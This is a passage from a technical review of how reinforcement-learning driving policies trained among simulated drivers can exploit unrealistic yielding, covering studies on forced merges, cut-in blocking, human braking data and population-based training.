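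These amounts are small, but they are averages over all traffic, and Tang and colleagues point out that highly interactive scenes are a small share of it. The faulty network would also have scored better on an ordinary benchmark, with 1.61 on a likelihood measure where lower is better, compared with 1.77 after the correction. Knowing the ego driver's plan in advance helps the network predict a recording, because the recorded driver carried out that plan.

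A simulated driver that chooses its actions step by step is not given the ego vehicle's plan, which removes this channel. Selection in the data can still bias the model when the recordings omit cues that people acted on. Suppose people move over only after the driver behind has waved them in, and the recordings don't show the wave. In the data, a car halfway across the lane line will then nearly always have a driver behind it who is willing to let it in. The model learns that a car in this position makes the follower brake, so a policy can get the simulated driver to brake by putting the ego vehicle there without waiting for a wave.

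### Treating a lucky outcome as a choice

A planner can be too optimistic even when its model of yielding is accurate. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that train one network to continue a sequence of situations, actions and rewards, much as a language model continues a text. These methods pick an action by looking for a continuation with a high return. But the planner controls only the ego vehicle's actions in that continuation, not the other drivers' responses.

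They illustrate this with two actions. The first leads to a reward of +10 or −10 with equal probability, and the second to 6 or 4. The second is better on average, by 5 to 0, and also in the worst case. A search for the best continuation nevertheless picks the first, because only that action can lead to +10. In effect, the search solves the left problem below instead of the right one:

$$\max_{a}\max_{s'} R(a,s') \qquad\qquad \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(a,s')\right]$$

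If followers yield in 60 percent of cases, such a search can plan a forced merge as though all of them did.

In a simulated test, the ego vehicle follows another car, which brakes hard at the last moment in half of the runs and speeds away in the other half. The ego vehicle earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. Decision Transformer takes a target return as input and picks the actions that usually go with that return. When Villaflor and colleagues set the target to the highest return in the data, the ego vehicle crashed every time the lead car braked. With a lower target it never crashed, but it drove too slowly when the lead car sped away.

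Their own method trains separate networks to model the ego vehicle's behavior and the world's responses. It combines every candidate plan with every predicted response, up to 256 combinations, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case outcome. It avoided every crash in this test and scored 78.5 points, nearly as many as the best of the hand-written controllers that produced the data.

The evidence for the bias is weaker on harder benchmarks. Villaflor and colleagues tested the methods in a simulated town absent from the training data. Decision Transformer with the highest target completed 92 percent of routes, compared with 96.3 percent for their own method, but Decision Transformer's results varied by 7.1 points between training runs. A conventional reinforcement learning method trained on the same recordings completed 99 percent.

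Planning for the worst case has drawbacks in dense traffic. If the model predicts even one follower who refuses to yield, the ego vehicle may never merge. If the data contained no such followers and the model therefore cannot produce one, even the worst predicted case is a driver who yields.

Ordinary reinforcement learning in a closed loop doesn't have this bias. If a policy forces its way in front of a partner who yields 60 percent of the time, it crashes the other 40 percent of the time, and those crashes lower its average return. Optimism is a danger mainly for planners that search a joint model of all the cars, and for policies that learn from recorded outcomes by aiming for a high return.

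### Situations missing from the recordings

A driver model has to produce some response even to situations unlike any in its data. In those situations, the simulated car might brake for no reason or fail to brake at all, and training the policy favors whichever error earns more reward. Suppose a policy compares 100 equally good maneuvers using a model whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the maneuver that looks best will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. If the errors are larger in situations outside the data, the maneuver that looks best will often be one that leads to such situations.

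Small errors also add up over time. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, cite a result that a model with error rate $\varepsilon$ can accumulate error on the order of $\varepsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps, so doubling the length of a simulation could quadruple the error. They add that optimizing a plan against a fixed model leads to situations unlike the training data, which makes the model less accurate just when the planner relies on it.

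Tang and colleagues think a model trained only on recordings generally cannot be accurate for every plan a planner might try. They recommend a detector that flags plans unlike anything in the data, so that the planner can't use them to exploit the model. For a merging policy, the detector would have to accept firm but ordinary merges and reject forced ones, though the two may differ by only a few meters.

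Missing data can also make a policy too timid. Swamy and colleagues simulated a robot car in the middle lane with trucks ahead of it and a human car behind it. The most rewarding maneuver was to merge left in front of the human, who would slow down. The planner predicted the human's behavior with a neural network trained on recordings in which the robot car had driven past the human at constant speed. These recordings contained almost no examples of a human making room, so the robot car waited for the human to pass. Collecting more data while driving didn't help, because the robot car never tried the merge and the new data therefore didn't include the human's response. Only a network trained on data from nearly ideal merges predicted that the human would yield.

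Driver models learned from data can therefore lead to either error. The planner in this experiment needed examples of the human's response, but a reinforcement learning policy tries random actions and may by chance find a false yield that is not in any recording.

### A policy that learned to block cut-ins

*PredictionNet* (Kamenev, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained a policy inside a learned model of traffic. The model, a network developed at NVIDIA, takes a top-down picture of the road and predicts the motion of every car at once. It becomes a simulator when run in a loop. The researchers added a small policy network to control the ego vehicle's acceleration, and trained it by reinforcement learning with two other cars, one in front and one in the next lane.

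In one task, the neighboring vehicle cut in whenever it detected a gap between the ego vehicle and the car in front, and each cut-in counted as a failure. Cruise control failed in 88 percent of tests. The original network, which imitated human drivers without reinforcement learning, failed in 56 percent. The trained policy failed in 2 percent because it had learned to speed up and close the gap.

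The test was very small. Kamenev and colleagues describe it as ten runs in one part of the paper and as ten episodes in another. A failure rate of 2 percent is impossible with ten episodes, so each run probably contained several episodes.

The result also depends on the neighbor backing off. The failure rate doesn't show whether the policy closed the gap before the neighbor started to move over, which is ordinary, if discourteous, driving, or afterward, which is a forcing maneuver. To find out whether the policy was exploiting the neighbor, a tester would have to replace the neighbor with one that completes the cut-in.

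The reward may be part of the problem, because it gave a cut-in and a collision the same penalty of 1. Suppose the neighbor backs off with probability $q$ when the ego vehicle speeds up, and the cars collide otherwise. Ignoring the smaller terms for smooth driving, the average penalty is $1-q$ for blocking and 1 for letting the neighbor in. Blocking therefore has the lower average penalty at any $q$ above zero, even if drivers hardly ever back off. With a collision penalty of 100, $q$ would have to be above 0.99. As with forced merges, even that penalty has no effect if the simulated neighbor always backs off.

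In a second task, the car in front braked hard. The trained policy kept a lower speed and never failed, while cruise control failed every time. This success is more convincing because it doesn't require the other driver to respond.

Kamenev and colleagues also used the prediction network with a conventional planner to drive a real car for about 530 km in Washington state and California, and they attributed no safety takeovers to the network. They left transferring the reinforcement learning policy to a real car for future work, so they did not learn how human drivers would react to being blocked.

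### Drivers who depart from the model

Swamy and colleagues also tested what happens when a planner's assumptions about people are wrong. Besides the neural network, they used a structured model in which the human pursues goals such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and knows the robot car's plan. Tang and colleagues warn that this foresight is unrealistic. Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated human in eight ways. One version had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, one panicked when another car came close, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot car.

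The planner with the structured model performed surprisingly well. With the aggressive human, it wrongly predicted that the human would slow down considerably, so it merged in front and earned more reward than the neural network's cautious plan. The planner planned only a few steps ahead, too few to capture the benefit of merging, and the false prediction happened to compensate for that.

A planner can thus overestimate how much the human will yield and still earn more reward. But Swamy and colleagues measured reward rather than collisions, and they say the extra reward depended on the reward function they had specified. Several of their changes also made the human slower, which made merging easier. The robot car replanned after every step, so it could correct some mistakes before they became serious. In an earlier version of the task, the robot car approached from behind to make the human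 move over, and almost any wrong prediction led to the right plan. Swamy and colleagues warn that wrong assumptions could do harm in other environments.

### Realism scores

The best-known public comparison of learned traffic models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023. Each entry generates 32 eight-second continuations of a recorded scene. The score reflects how probable the real continuation is under the distribution of simulated ones, on measures such as speed, distance to other cars, collisions and leaving the road. A model can therefore score well without reproducing the exact path each driver took.

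An error that appears only in forced merges barely changes such a score. If one interaction in 1,000 is a forced merge, and the simulated follower always yields while people yield 70 percent of the time, the model is wrong in 0.03 percent of all interactions.

As of October 2026, researchers have no widely adopted measure of how useful a model of human behavior is for training a robot, according to Jiang and colleagues, who found in their tests that realism scores aren't a reliable way to choose the best training partner. The lack of such a measure matters more with world models that generate whole scenes, because the same network may produce the road, the cars' motion and the drivers' responses, and a policy can exploit an error in any of them. Companies such as Baidu already train in generated traffic but have published little about how the simulated drivers respond to a forced merge.

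A developer could measure this directly by having the ego vehicle force the same merge a few hundred times, with the simulated follower free to respond, and counting how often the follower yields. The ego vehicle must not back out when the follower holds its speed, or the count will be biased toward yielding, as the recordings are. The developer would then need to compare the result with how often people yield to such a merge.

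## How real drivers respond to forced maneuvers

A forced merge that a policy learned in simulation will work on a real road if people give way as often, as soon and as hard as the simulated driver did. People can also make up for a shortfall in one respect with another, since a driver who starts braking early need not brake hard. In the earlier cut-in formula, the gap needed depends on the closing speed $\Delta v$, the braking rate $B$ and the delay $\tau$, counted here from the ego vehicle's entry into the lane. If the ego vehicle leaves a gap $s$ and holds its speed, the merge ends without a crash with probability

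$$p_{\text{safe}} = \Pr\left(\text{the driver yields and } \Delta v\,\tau + \frac{\Delta v^2}{2B} \le s\right)$$

With a gap of 15 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² must start within 0.88 seconds to avoid a collision, and one who brakes at 4 m/s² must start within 0.25 seconds. The merge is an exploit if $p_{\text{safe}}$ is above the break-even yield probability with the simulated driver but below it with people.

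### How often people yield

To calculate the probability that a driver yields, a researcher has to count all the attempts to make drivers yield and the drivers who did. Both are hard to count from traffic recordings.

highD, the set of drone recordings from German motorways that Jiang and colleagues used, contains many cut-ins. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, used it to predict when a driver will cut in. A situation counts as an opportunity if, for at least one second, the driver is beside a gap of 1.0 to 4.5 seconds in the next lane and the speeds of the driver and the follower there differ by 0.9 to 8.9 m/s. The data contain 880,545 samples of this kind, and in about 21.5 percent of them the driver moved over within the next three seconds.

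That percentage measures how often people cut in, and the samples aren't labeled for whether the follower gave way. Many samples must also come from successive moments of the same lane change, because counting each one as a separate encounter would give about 189,000 cut-ins by the roughly 110,000 vehicles in the recordings.

Song does model the follower, who either yields or maintains speed:

$$P(\text{yield}) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_{\text{yield}}}}{e^{\lambda U_{\text{yield}}} + e^{\lambda U_{\text{maintain}}}}$$

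$U$ is how much the follower values each option, and $\lambda$ is how consistently the follower picks the better one. In the simplest version of the model, the follower values both options equally, so it yields with probability one half however small the gap is. In three of the four versions, the value of cutting in doesn't depend on what the follower does, so the yield probability has no effect on the predicted cut-ins. These versions could therefore predict cut-ins well even if their yield probabilities were completely wrong.

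The gaps on the German motorway are also larger than those in the exploits that matter most. At 20 m/s, a gap of 1.0 to 4.5 seconds is 20 to 90 m long. In the dense-traffic merge of Saxena and colleagues, the gaps start at 0.5 to 3 m and the cars barely move, so even a perfect count of how often motorway drivers yield would be weak evidence about that situation.

Near-crashes come closer to forced maneuvers. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) studied 38 of them from SHRP2, a project that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving in six regions of the United States over two years. In each case, a slower car moved abruptly into the lane ahead, and the driver behind braked. When the researchers simulated the events without that driver's reaction, the cars collided in 24 of the 38. In those 24 events, the real driver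 had therefore given way to a forcing maneuver in the strict sense.

This doesn't mean that 100 percent of drivers yield, because SHRP2 found most of its near-crashes by searching for hard braking or swerving. Suppose 1,000 drivers are cut off, of whom 800 brake hard, 150 slow down early and 50 don't react. The search would find only the 800 who braked hard, and it would find the same 800 if 50 had slowed down early and 150 hadn't reacted. Drivers who didn't react would appear in the data only if they crashed or someone happened to notice the event.

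The other 14 events ended without contact even when the simulated driver did nothing. Hard braking therefore doesn't prove that a merge depended on it to avoid a collision, and a count of hard braking behind an automated car would include some merges that didn't.

### How soon people brake

UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for approving automated lane-keeping systems. Its annex of guidance on critical traffic scenarios contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver. When another car cuts off an automated car, the automated car should prevent any crash that the modeled driver could have prevented. The models can also represent the driver behind the ego vehicle, to estimate what an attentive driver could do.

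Performance model 1 assumes that a car may wander up to 0.375 m to either side of the center of its lane. Once a neighboring car goes beyond that, the modeled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the cars are less than 2 seconds from a collision at their current speeds, and the braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds. According to Olleja and colleagues, the regulation doesn't give a source or reason for these values.

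Performance model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model, grades danger on a scale from 0 to 1. It predicts the paths of both cars and brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

Olleja and colleagues put each model in the place of the human driver in the 38 events, while the car cutting in repeated its recorded path:

| | Human drivers | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
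|---|---|---|---|
| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Median position of the other car when braking began | 0.23 m before the lane line | 0.24 m past the line | 0.30 m before the line |
| Median start of braking compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Most of these people started to brake before the other car had reached their lane. In the older highway-env code, an IDM driver reacts without delay, but only once the side of a 2 m wide car touches the lane line. At an assumed sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, the other car would take about half a second to cover the remaining 0.23 m, so the typical driver in this sample would have started braking about half a second before the IDM car. When a car moves over gradually, an attentive person may give way at least as soon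 as the simulated driver.

A sudden move leaves less time. Take a lane 3.5 m wide and a car 2 m wide. The car's side is 0.375 m from the lane line when it leaves the zone in which Performance model 1 ignores it. At a sideways speed $u$, it will be

$$1.15\,u - 0.375$$

meters past the line when the model starts to brake, provided the cars are close enough to trigger braking. That is 0.2 m at 0.5 m/s but almost 0.8 m at 1 m/s. All three of the model's crashes happened when the other car moved sideways relatively fast. The people in the same events avoided a crash, so they evidently picked up the danger sooner than the model's fixed delay allows.

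A policy trained among simulated drivers who respond instantly to a car's position has little reason to warn them by signaling or by moving over slowly enough for the driver behind to see what is happening. On a real road, with that warning, the driver might start braking before the car enters the lane rather than after. The same gap could therefore be safe for a slow lane change but unsafe for a quick one, even though both worked equally well in training.

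Neither of the regulation's models would be an ideal simulated driver to train against. The Fuzzy Safety Model started braking more than 2 seconds before the human in five of the 38 events. Olleja and colleagues also cite an earlier test on highD in which it often reacted to neighboring cars that never crossed the lane line. A policy could learn to slow such a driver by drifting within its own lane. Performance model 1 brakes later than people do in most cases, so training against it would encourage more caution, but it doesn't simulate a driver looking away from the road.

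The drivers in the 38 events were also paying attention. The selection excluded near-crashes to which distraction contributed, those in which the driver steered instead of braking, and those in very slow traffic. Two thirds of the remaining drivers were under 35. Olleja and colleagues think the sample is closer to average drivers, or to somewhat less safe ones, than to especially careful ones. But it can't show how a driver who looks up two seconds too late would respond, and a forced merge is most likely to end in a crash with such a driver. If 5 percent of drivers behind the ego vehicle look up too late (an assumed figure), at most 95 percent of tight merges can succeed. A 95 percent success rate would make forcing a merge worthwhile at the break-even value of 0.833 from Tang's rewards, but not at the 0.983 that applies when waiting is rewarded almost as much as merging.

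### How hard people brake

Braking strength is probably the smallest of the three problems. Performance model 1 reaches 7.6 m/s², close to the 8 m/s² that Kesting and colleagues took as the physical limit, and the Fuzzy Safety Model's 6 m/s² equals the cap in highway-env. Studies that Song cites found that drivers brake much harder when another car cuts in than during ordinary car-following.

These statements are mostly about what a driver can do. Olleja and colleagues compared the timing of braking, the position of the other car and the number of crashes, but not how hard the human drivers braked. They counted braking as starting when deceleration reached 0.2 m/s², which is barely noticeable. A driver counted as braking early may therefore just be easing off the accelerator, whereas an IDM car brakes at its limit from the first moment of a tight cut-in.

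At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a driver who immediately brakes at 7.6 m/s² needs a gap of 6.6 m to avoid a crash. If the braking builds up over 0.6 seconds, as in Performance model 1, the driver needs 9.5 m. If the model's full delay of 1.15 seconds also starts only when the ego vehicle is in the lane, the required gap rises to 21 m. A driver with no delay who never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs about 14 m. Weak braking can thus turn a successful merge into a crash, but a late start increases the required gap more.

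### A planner that expects people to brake

Some researchers have built cars that deliberately rely on other people's reactions and tested them with human participants. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argue that cars that only predict where others will go and stay out of their way are defensive and hard to interpret. Their planner instead predicts how the other driver will respond to each action the car might take. It searches for a plan directly rather than learning a policy by trial and error, but it depends on a model of the other driver, as a policy learned in simulation does.

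The model treats a person as someone who tries to maximize a reward, written as a weighted sum of features:

$$r_H(x,u_R,u_H) = w \cdot \phi(x,u_R,u_H)$$

Here $x$ is the positions and speeds of the cars, $u_R$ is the automated car's action and $u_H$ is the person's. The features $\phi$ include speed, distance from the lane center and the edge of the road, heading, and closeness to the other car. The weights $w$ come from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from behavior to the reward that would explain it. A person drives in a simulator, and the method looks for the weights under which that driving is most probable, assuming that

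$$P(u_H \mid x_0,w) \propto e^{R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H)}$$

where $R_H$ is the person's total reward over the next few moments, starting from the situation $x_0$. Good actions are likely under this assumption, but worse ones remain possible.

The planner then solves one optimization inside another:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0,u_R,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(x_0,u_R) \approx \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H)$$

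For each candidate plan, the planner works out the person's best response, then picks the plan with the highest reward for the car. Suppose a plan would move the car in front of a person. Holding speed would sharply reduce the person's reward for keeping a distance, while braking would only slightly reduce their reward for speed, so the model predicts braking. On their poster for the same work, Sadigh and colleagues compare their planner with one that treats the person as a moving obstacle. That planner merges behind the person, while theirs merges ahead because it predicts that the person will brake.

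When the method learns the weights, it allows for people who choose the worse action, but the planner assumes they always choose the best one. If braking is better than holding speed by 1 unit of reward and these are the only two options, the learned model gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, that a person will brake. The probability rises to 0.88 with an advantage of 2 units and 0.95 with 3, but the planner treats it as 1 in all three cases. If drivers braked with probability 0.73, a forced merge would lose points on average under Tang's rewards.

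The car is protected because it carries out only the first step of its plan and then plans again from the new situation. If the person hasn't started to slow, the next plan can take this into account. Safety then depends on whether the car detects this while it can still back out.

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner with people who drove the other car in a simulator. The planner's goals were specific changes in the person's driving. Its tactics came out of the optimization, and nobody programmed them. For example, the car merged in front of people to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. The researchers conclude that the car produced the intended changes in people's driving.

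This is evidence that a maneuver optimized against a model of a person can also work on actual people. However, the test conditions were similar to those used to build the model. The reward model came from demonstrations in a driving simulator, and the participants also drove in one, where a collision hurts nobody. The conclusion also concerns only whether people's driving shifted in the intended direction. Even if a maneuver slows the average driver, some drivers may not brake at all, and the yield probability depends on how common they are.

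Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, later had the car estimate the weights of the particular driver it was facing. The poster gives the reward for this version:

$$r_R = \mathcal{H}(b_t) - \mathcal{H}(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

$\mathcal{H}(b_t)$ is the car's uncertainty at time $t$ about the driver's style or attention, so the first two terms reward the car for learning about the driver, and $\lambda$ sets how much its own goal counts. For example, the car inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues report that such probing identified drivers' style or attention significantly better than passive observation did. A car that probes and then retreats from an inattentive driver passes the test for assertive driving, but a policy never needs to learn to do this if the simulated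 drivers it trains with always yield.

The planner's model of people also leaves out their attempts to change the car's plan. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later summary by Sadigh, describes the encounter as a leader–follower game in which the car commits to a plan and the person only responds to it. Real drivers often try to change another car's plan, for instance by speeding up so that a car in the next lane gives up trying to merge.

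### Drivers who learn the car's habits

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested how long people keep giving way to a planner of this type. Each participant met the automated car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, in random order. The car treated every meeting as a new game against the same model of a person.

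In one version of the study, 45 people watched an online animation of the start of each encounter and then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. In the other, 10 people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Since they might also improve just by getting used to the simulator, they first practiced without the automated car until they consistently reached expert-level scores.

The online participants passed the car significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first. The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection. At the roundabout, people rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so yielding could not decline much. The model accounted for speed, leaving the road and collisions, but not right of way, which may be why it was wrong there from the beginning.

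The participants who drove got further along the road in their last encounters than in their first, in all three settings. The combined result is highly significant, but it treats 30 pairs of measurements from 10 people as if they were independent. The results for each setting avoid this problem and are still significant. Getting further also doesn't show that the drivers refused to yield. Sagheb and colleagues write that the online participants learned to ignore the car, while those at the wheel learned to anticipate and avoid it.

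The automated car in this study was unusually provocative. Its reward was

$$r_R = -v_H - 10\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{collision}\}$$

where $v_H$ is the person's speed, so it was actively trying to slow people down. It also lost only 10 points for a collision, while it assumed that the person would lose 100. A car that merges because its lane is ending might get more patience from other drivers. And 36 encounters in one session are a faster course of lessons than anyone would get on the road. The study is good evidence that people can learn to resist such a car, but not of how quickly they would do so in traffic.

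A simulated driver with fixed settings can't learn in this way. An IDM car that has been cut off 36 times responds to the next cut-in exactly as it did to the first. Sagheb and colleagues propose a model with memory:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t,z^t), \qquad z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t,a_R^t,a_H^t,z^t,\phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t,a_R^t,a_H^t,\phi^t)$$

The person's action $a_H$ depends on the situation $s$ and on a hidden strategy $z$, such as driving defensively or aggressively. The strategy changes in response to the automated car's action $a_R$, and how it changes depends on a second hidden quantity, $\phi$, which can also change. In a further study with 20 people in a driving simulator, a planner based on this idea maintained its influence on them across more than 25 encounters better than existing methods did.

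A yield probability that someone measures on a car's first day may therefore not last. Suppose that people yield with probability 0.95 at first, that this falls toward 0.60 as they get to know the car, and that each encounter closes a tenth of the remaining distance:

$$p_n = 0.60 + 0.35 \cdot 0.9^{\,n}$$

After four encounters the probability is 0.830, just below the break-even value of 0.833. The numbers are invented, but a maneuver can become an exploit in this way without any change to the policy. Automated fleets are especially exposed to this because, while a pushy human driver mostly meets strangers, the cars in a fleet may all run the same policy, so people who learn to handle one car can handle the others.

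Sagheb and colleagues cite work suggesting that people have new expectations about how closely they can follow automated cars and hold those cars more responsible for avoiding incidents. A driver with that attitude might leave the ego vehicle less room and brake later. An aggressive automated car may instead make some people drive more defensively. Every encounter in the study involved an automated car, so the results show that people learned its habits, but they don't show whether people would treat a car differently just because they recognized it as automated.

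### What road data can show

None of these studies took a policy that had learned to force its way in among simulated drivers and tested it with real drivers on a road. Kamenev and colleagues tested their policy for blocking cut-ins only in simulation. Waymo uses reinforcement learning and its cars drive on public roads, but that doesn't show how often they merge into gaps that require someone else to brake, or whether they learned to do so by training against simulated drivers.

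Crash statistics would be indirect evidence of whether a fleet's driving policy had learned in simulation to rely on other drivers braking. When a person brakes in time, a forced merge leaves no crash to report, so a fleet could rely heavily on other drivers and still have a good record. When there is a crash, the cause could be the policy, the sensors, a prediction error or a driver who would have hit any car. A rise in complaints about cut-ins after a software update would suggest that the cars had become more assertive, but it wouldn't show that their simulated training partners were the reason.

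An experiment could isolate that reason by comparing two policies that share an algorithm, reward and roads and differ only in their training partners. Policy $A$ would train among drivers who always yield, and policy $B$ among drivers who yield as often and as quickly as people do, as far as anyone can measure it. The researchers would then test both policies among policy $A$'s simulated partners and among people. As in the Waymax comparison, they would measure how much more the collision rate rises for policy $A$ than for policy $B$ when people replace the simulated partners. To attribute the difference to forcing, they would have to count separately the collisions that followed a cut-in by the ego vehicle.

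The participants would have to be safe but still feel that something was at stake. They could drive a real car on a closed track while a headset showed them the ego vehicle as a computer-generated image. In some randomly chosen runs, the ego vehicle would complete its merge whatever the participant did, so that the data would include drivers who don't yield. The researchers would record whether and how hard each participant braked, and where the ego vehicle was when they did. They could then program the simulated driver with those responses and check whether policy $A$ crashed about as often in the simulator as it did on the track.

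The study would measure adaptation by bringing participants back over several weeks. Half would see a car marked as automated, and the other half would see an ordinary-looking car with the same policy. This would separate the effect of recognizing an automated car from the effect of learning how it drives. Some runs should include a distracting task, such as changing the radio station, because testing only attentive drivers would make the policy look safer than it is.

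A moderate number of participants could expose a crude exploit. If 180 of 200 people yielded on their first encounter, the 95 percent confidence interval for the yield probability would run from about 0.85 to 0.93. This would rule out the probability of 0.99 or more that a simulated driver might have had, but the whole interval would still be above the break-even value of 0.833. Showing that a maneuver is safe takes far more data. With no crashes in $n$ independent runs, the 95 percent upper limit on the crash rate is about $3/n$, so bringing that limit down to one crash in 10,000 merges would take about 30,000 runs without a crash.

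## Training against a varied population of drivers

A policy that trains only among drivers who always yield never finds out what happens when one refuses. Population training tries to fix this by drawing the simulated drivers in each episode from a varied set. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of driver models and $J(\pi,\mu)$ the average return of policy $\pi$ among drivers of type $\mu$. Training then looks for

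$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[J(\pi,\mu)\right]$$

Because this is an average, gains with common drivers can outweigh crashes with rare ones. (Adversarial training instead emphasizes the drivers with whom the policy does worst.)

### Why variety alone is not enough

Take the rewards from Tang's merge again, with +100 for success, −500 for a collision and 0 for waiting. Suppose the population contains polite drivers who yield with probability 0.95, moderate ones who yield with probability 0.6 and stubborn ones who yield with probability 0.1. The result depends on how many there are of each:

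| | Gain from forcing | Share in an even population | Share in a mostly polite population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite (0.95) | +70 | 1/3 | 90% |
| Moderate (0.6) | −140 | 1/3 | 5% |
| Stubborn (0.1) | −440 | 1/3 | 5% |
| Average yield probability | | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Average gain from forcing every driver | | −170 | +34 |
| Average gain from forcing only polite drivers | | +23 | +63 |

A policy that can't tell the drivers apart learns to wait when it trains against the even population. Against the mostly polite population, it still learns to force its way in, although one driver in ten is difficult and 11 of every 100 attempts end in a crash. If all the drivers were either polite or stubborn, about 14 percent would have to be stubborn before waiting became better than forcing.

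A policy that can tell the drivers apart tries to force only the polite ones to yield, whatever the mix of drivers. In the mostly polite population, this cuts crashes from 11 to 4.5 per 100 encounters and nearly doubles the average gain. The policy still crashes with one polite driver in twenty, a risk worth taking under this reward.

The policy has to infer a driver's type from the driver's behavior, and the same behavior may indicate something different on the road. Suppose the polite simulated drivers also keep longer gaps because one setting controls both traits. The policy could learn that a long gap means the driver will yield. A real driver may leave a long gap because she is looking at her phone, and forcing a merge in front of her would exploit a pattern learned from the simulated drivers. The developer has to get the mix of types right and make sure that the behavior that identifies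 each type resembles what the policy will encounter on the road.

### Randomizing the settings of a rule-based driver

The simplest way to create a population is to give each IDM car different settings. Tang draws each car's desired speed from a range of 10 to 20 m/s and also varies the starting speeds and accelerations. This makes the traffic less uniform, but it may hardly affect how the cars respond to a forced merge.

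In the earlier cut-in example, an IDM car is travelling at 20 m/s with the ego vehicle 15 m ahead at 10 m/s. The formula gives an acceleration of about −31 m/s² for a time headway of 0.5 seconds and −79 m/s² for a headway of 2.5 seconds. No car can brake that hard, so both drivers immediately brake at the physical limit. The policy that cuts in therefore gets the same response from both, even though in ordinary traffic the first tailgates and the second keeps well back.

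Randomizing the reaction delay would matter more. Suppose the delay varies evenly between 0 and 1.5 seconds and every driver brakes at up to 8 m/s². Only 58 percent of drivers could then stop within a 15 m gap. To reach the break-even yield probability of 0.833, the policy would need a gap of at least 18.75 m, three times the 6.25 m that is enough when every driver reacts instantly.

Randomization works well for the physics of the ego vehicle. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) multiplied every steering and acceleration command by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1, drawn separately for each vehicle. Without this variation, their policies steered too much or too little in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with more complex vehicle dynamics, and made no meaningful progress. An engineer can measure how a car responds to its steering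 and choose a range that includes the real value. It is harder to choose a range for how people respond to a forced merge, because the data on those responses are poor.

### Hidden cooperation levels

In their 2019 study, Bouton and colleagues varied the yielding itself. The ego vehicle approaches a merge point from a ramp, and each driver on the main road has a cooperation level $c$ between 0 and 1. The driver estimates how long both cars will take to reach the merge point at their current speeds, and yields if

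$$T_{\text{ego}} < c\, T_{\text{driver}}$$

The driver yields by following the IDM as though the ego vehicle were already in front. A driver with $c=1$ yields to any car that would arrive first, while one with $c=0$ ignores the ego vehicle until it passes the merge point.

The ego vehicle can influence who yields by changing its speed. Suppose a driver is 4 seconds from the merge point. If the ego vehicle would arrive in 3 seconds, only drivers with $c$ above 0.75 yield, which is a quarter of them when $c$ is drawn uniformly. If it speeds up to arrive in 1 second, three quarters yield.

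The ego vehicle can't observe $c$, so the researchers gave one policy an estimate that updates every half second:

$$\theta' = \frac{L_1\theta}{L_1\theta + L_0(1-\theta)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the estimated probability that the driver is cooperative. $L_1$ and $L_0$ are the probabilities of the driver's latest movement if $c$ is 1 or 0, respectively, the only two values the estimate considers. The calculation allows for random errors of about 1 m/s in speed, because otherwise a single observation would be enough to decide between the two values. If a cooperative driver should now be 1 m/s slower than an uncooperative one, and the observed speed exactly matches the slower speed, then speed alone raises an initial estimate of 0.5 to 0.62. After four such observations, or two seconds, the estimate reaches 0.88.

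Bouton and colleagues tested each policy in 1,000 runs, with 10 to 14 cars on a 150 m stretch of main road. The policy without the estimate collided in about 2 percent of runs, compared with about 0.6 percent for both the policy with the estimate and one that could observe $c$ directly. Telling drivers apart therefore prevented roughly two thirds of the collisions in this test.

Planners that search ahead using a fixed assumption about other drivers did much worse. The one that assumed cooperation from every driver merged fastest, while the one that assumed cooperation from none was slowest and timed out most often. Both collided in far more than 1 percent of runs. A planner given the true cooperation levels had no collisions but still timed out in a significant number of runs.

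The tests favored the method because the test drivers came from the same population as the training partners, and the estimate used the same driver model that moved the cars. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that this model may not represent human drivers precisely. Drivers in the population differ only in whether they make room before the merge point. After the ego vehicle passes that point, every driver follows the ordinary IDM and brakes without delay. A policy trained in this population could learn whom to merge in front of and still rely on every driver to brake once it is in front of them, as in the dense-traffic merge of Saxena and colleagues.

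Varying the drivers didn't prevent excessive caution either. When the researchers started training in dense traffic, the policy learned to sit still in the merge lane. They had to train it in lighter traffic first so that it would learn to merge.

### Mixing recordings with reactive drivers

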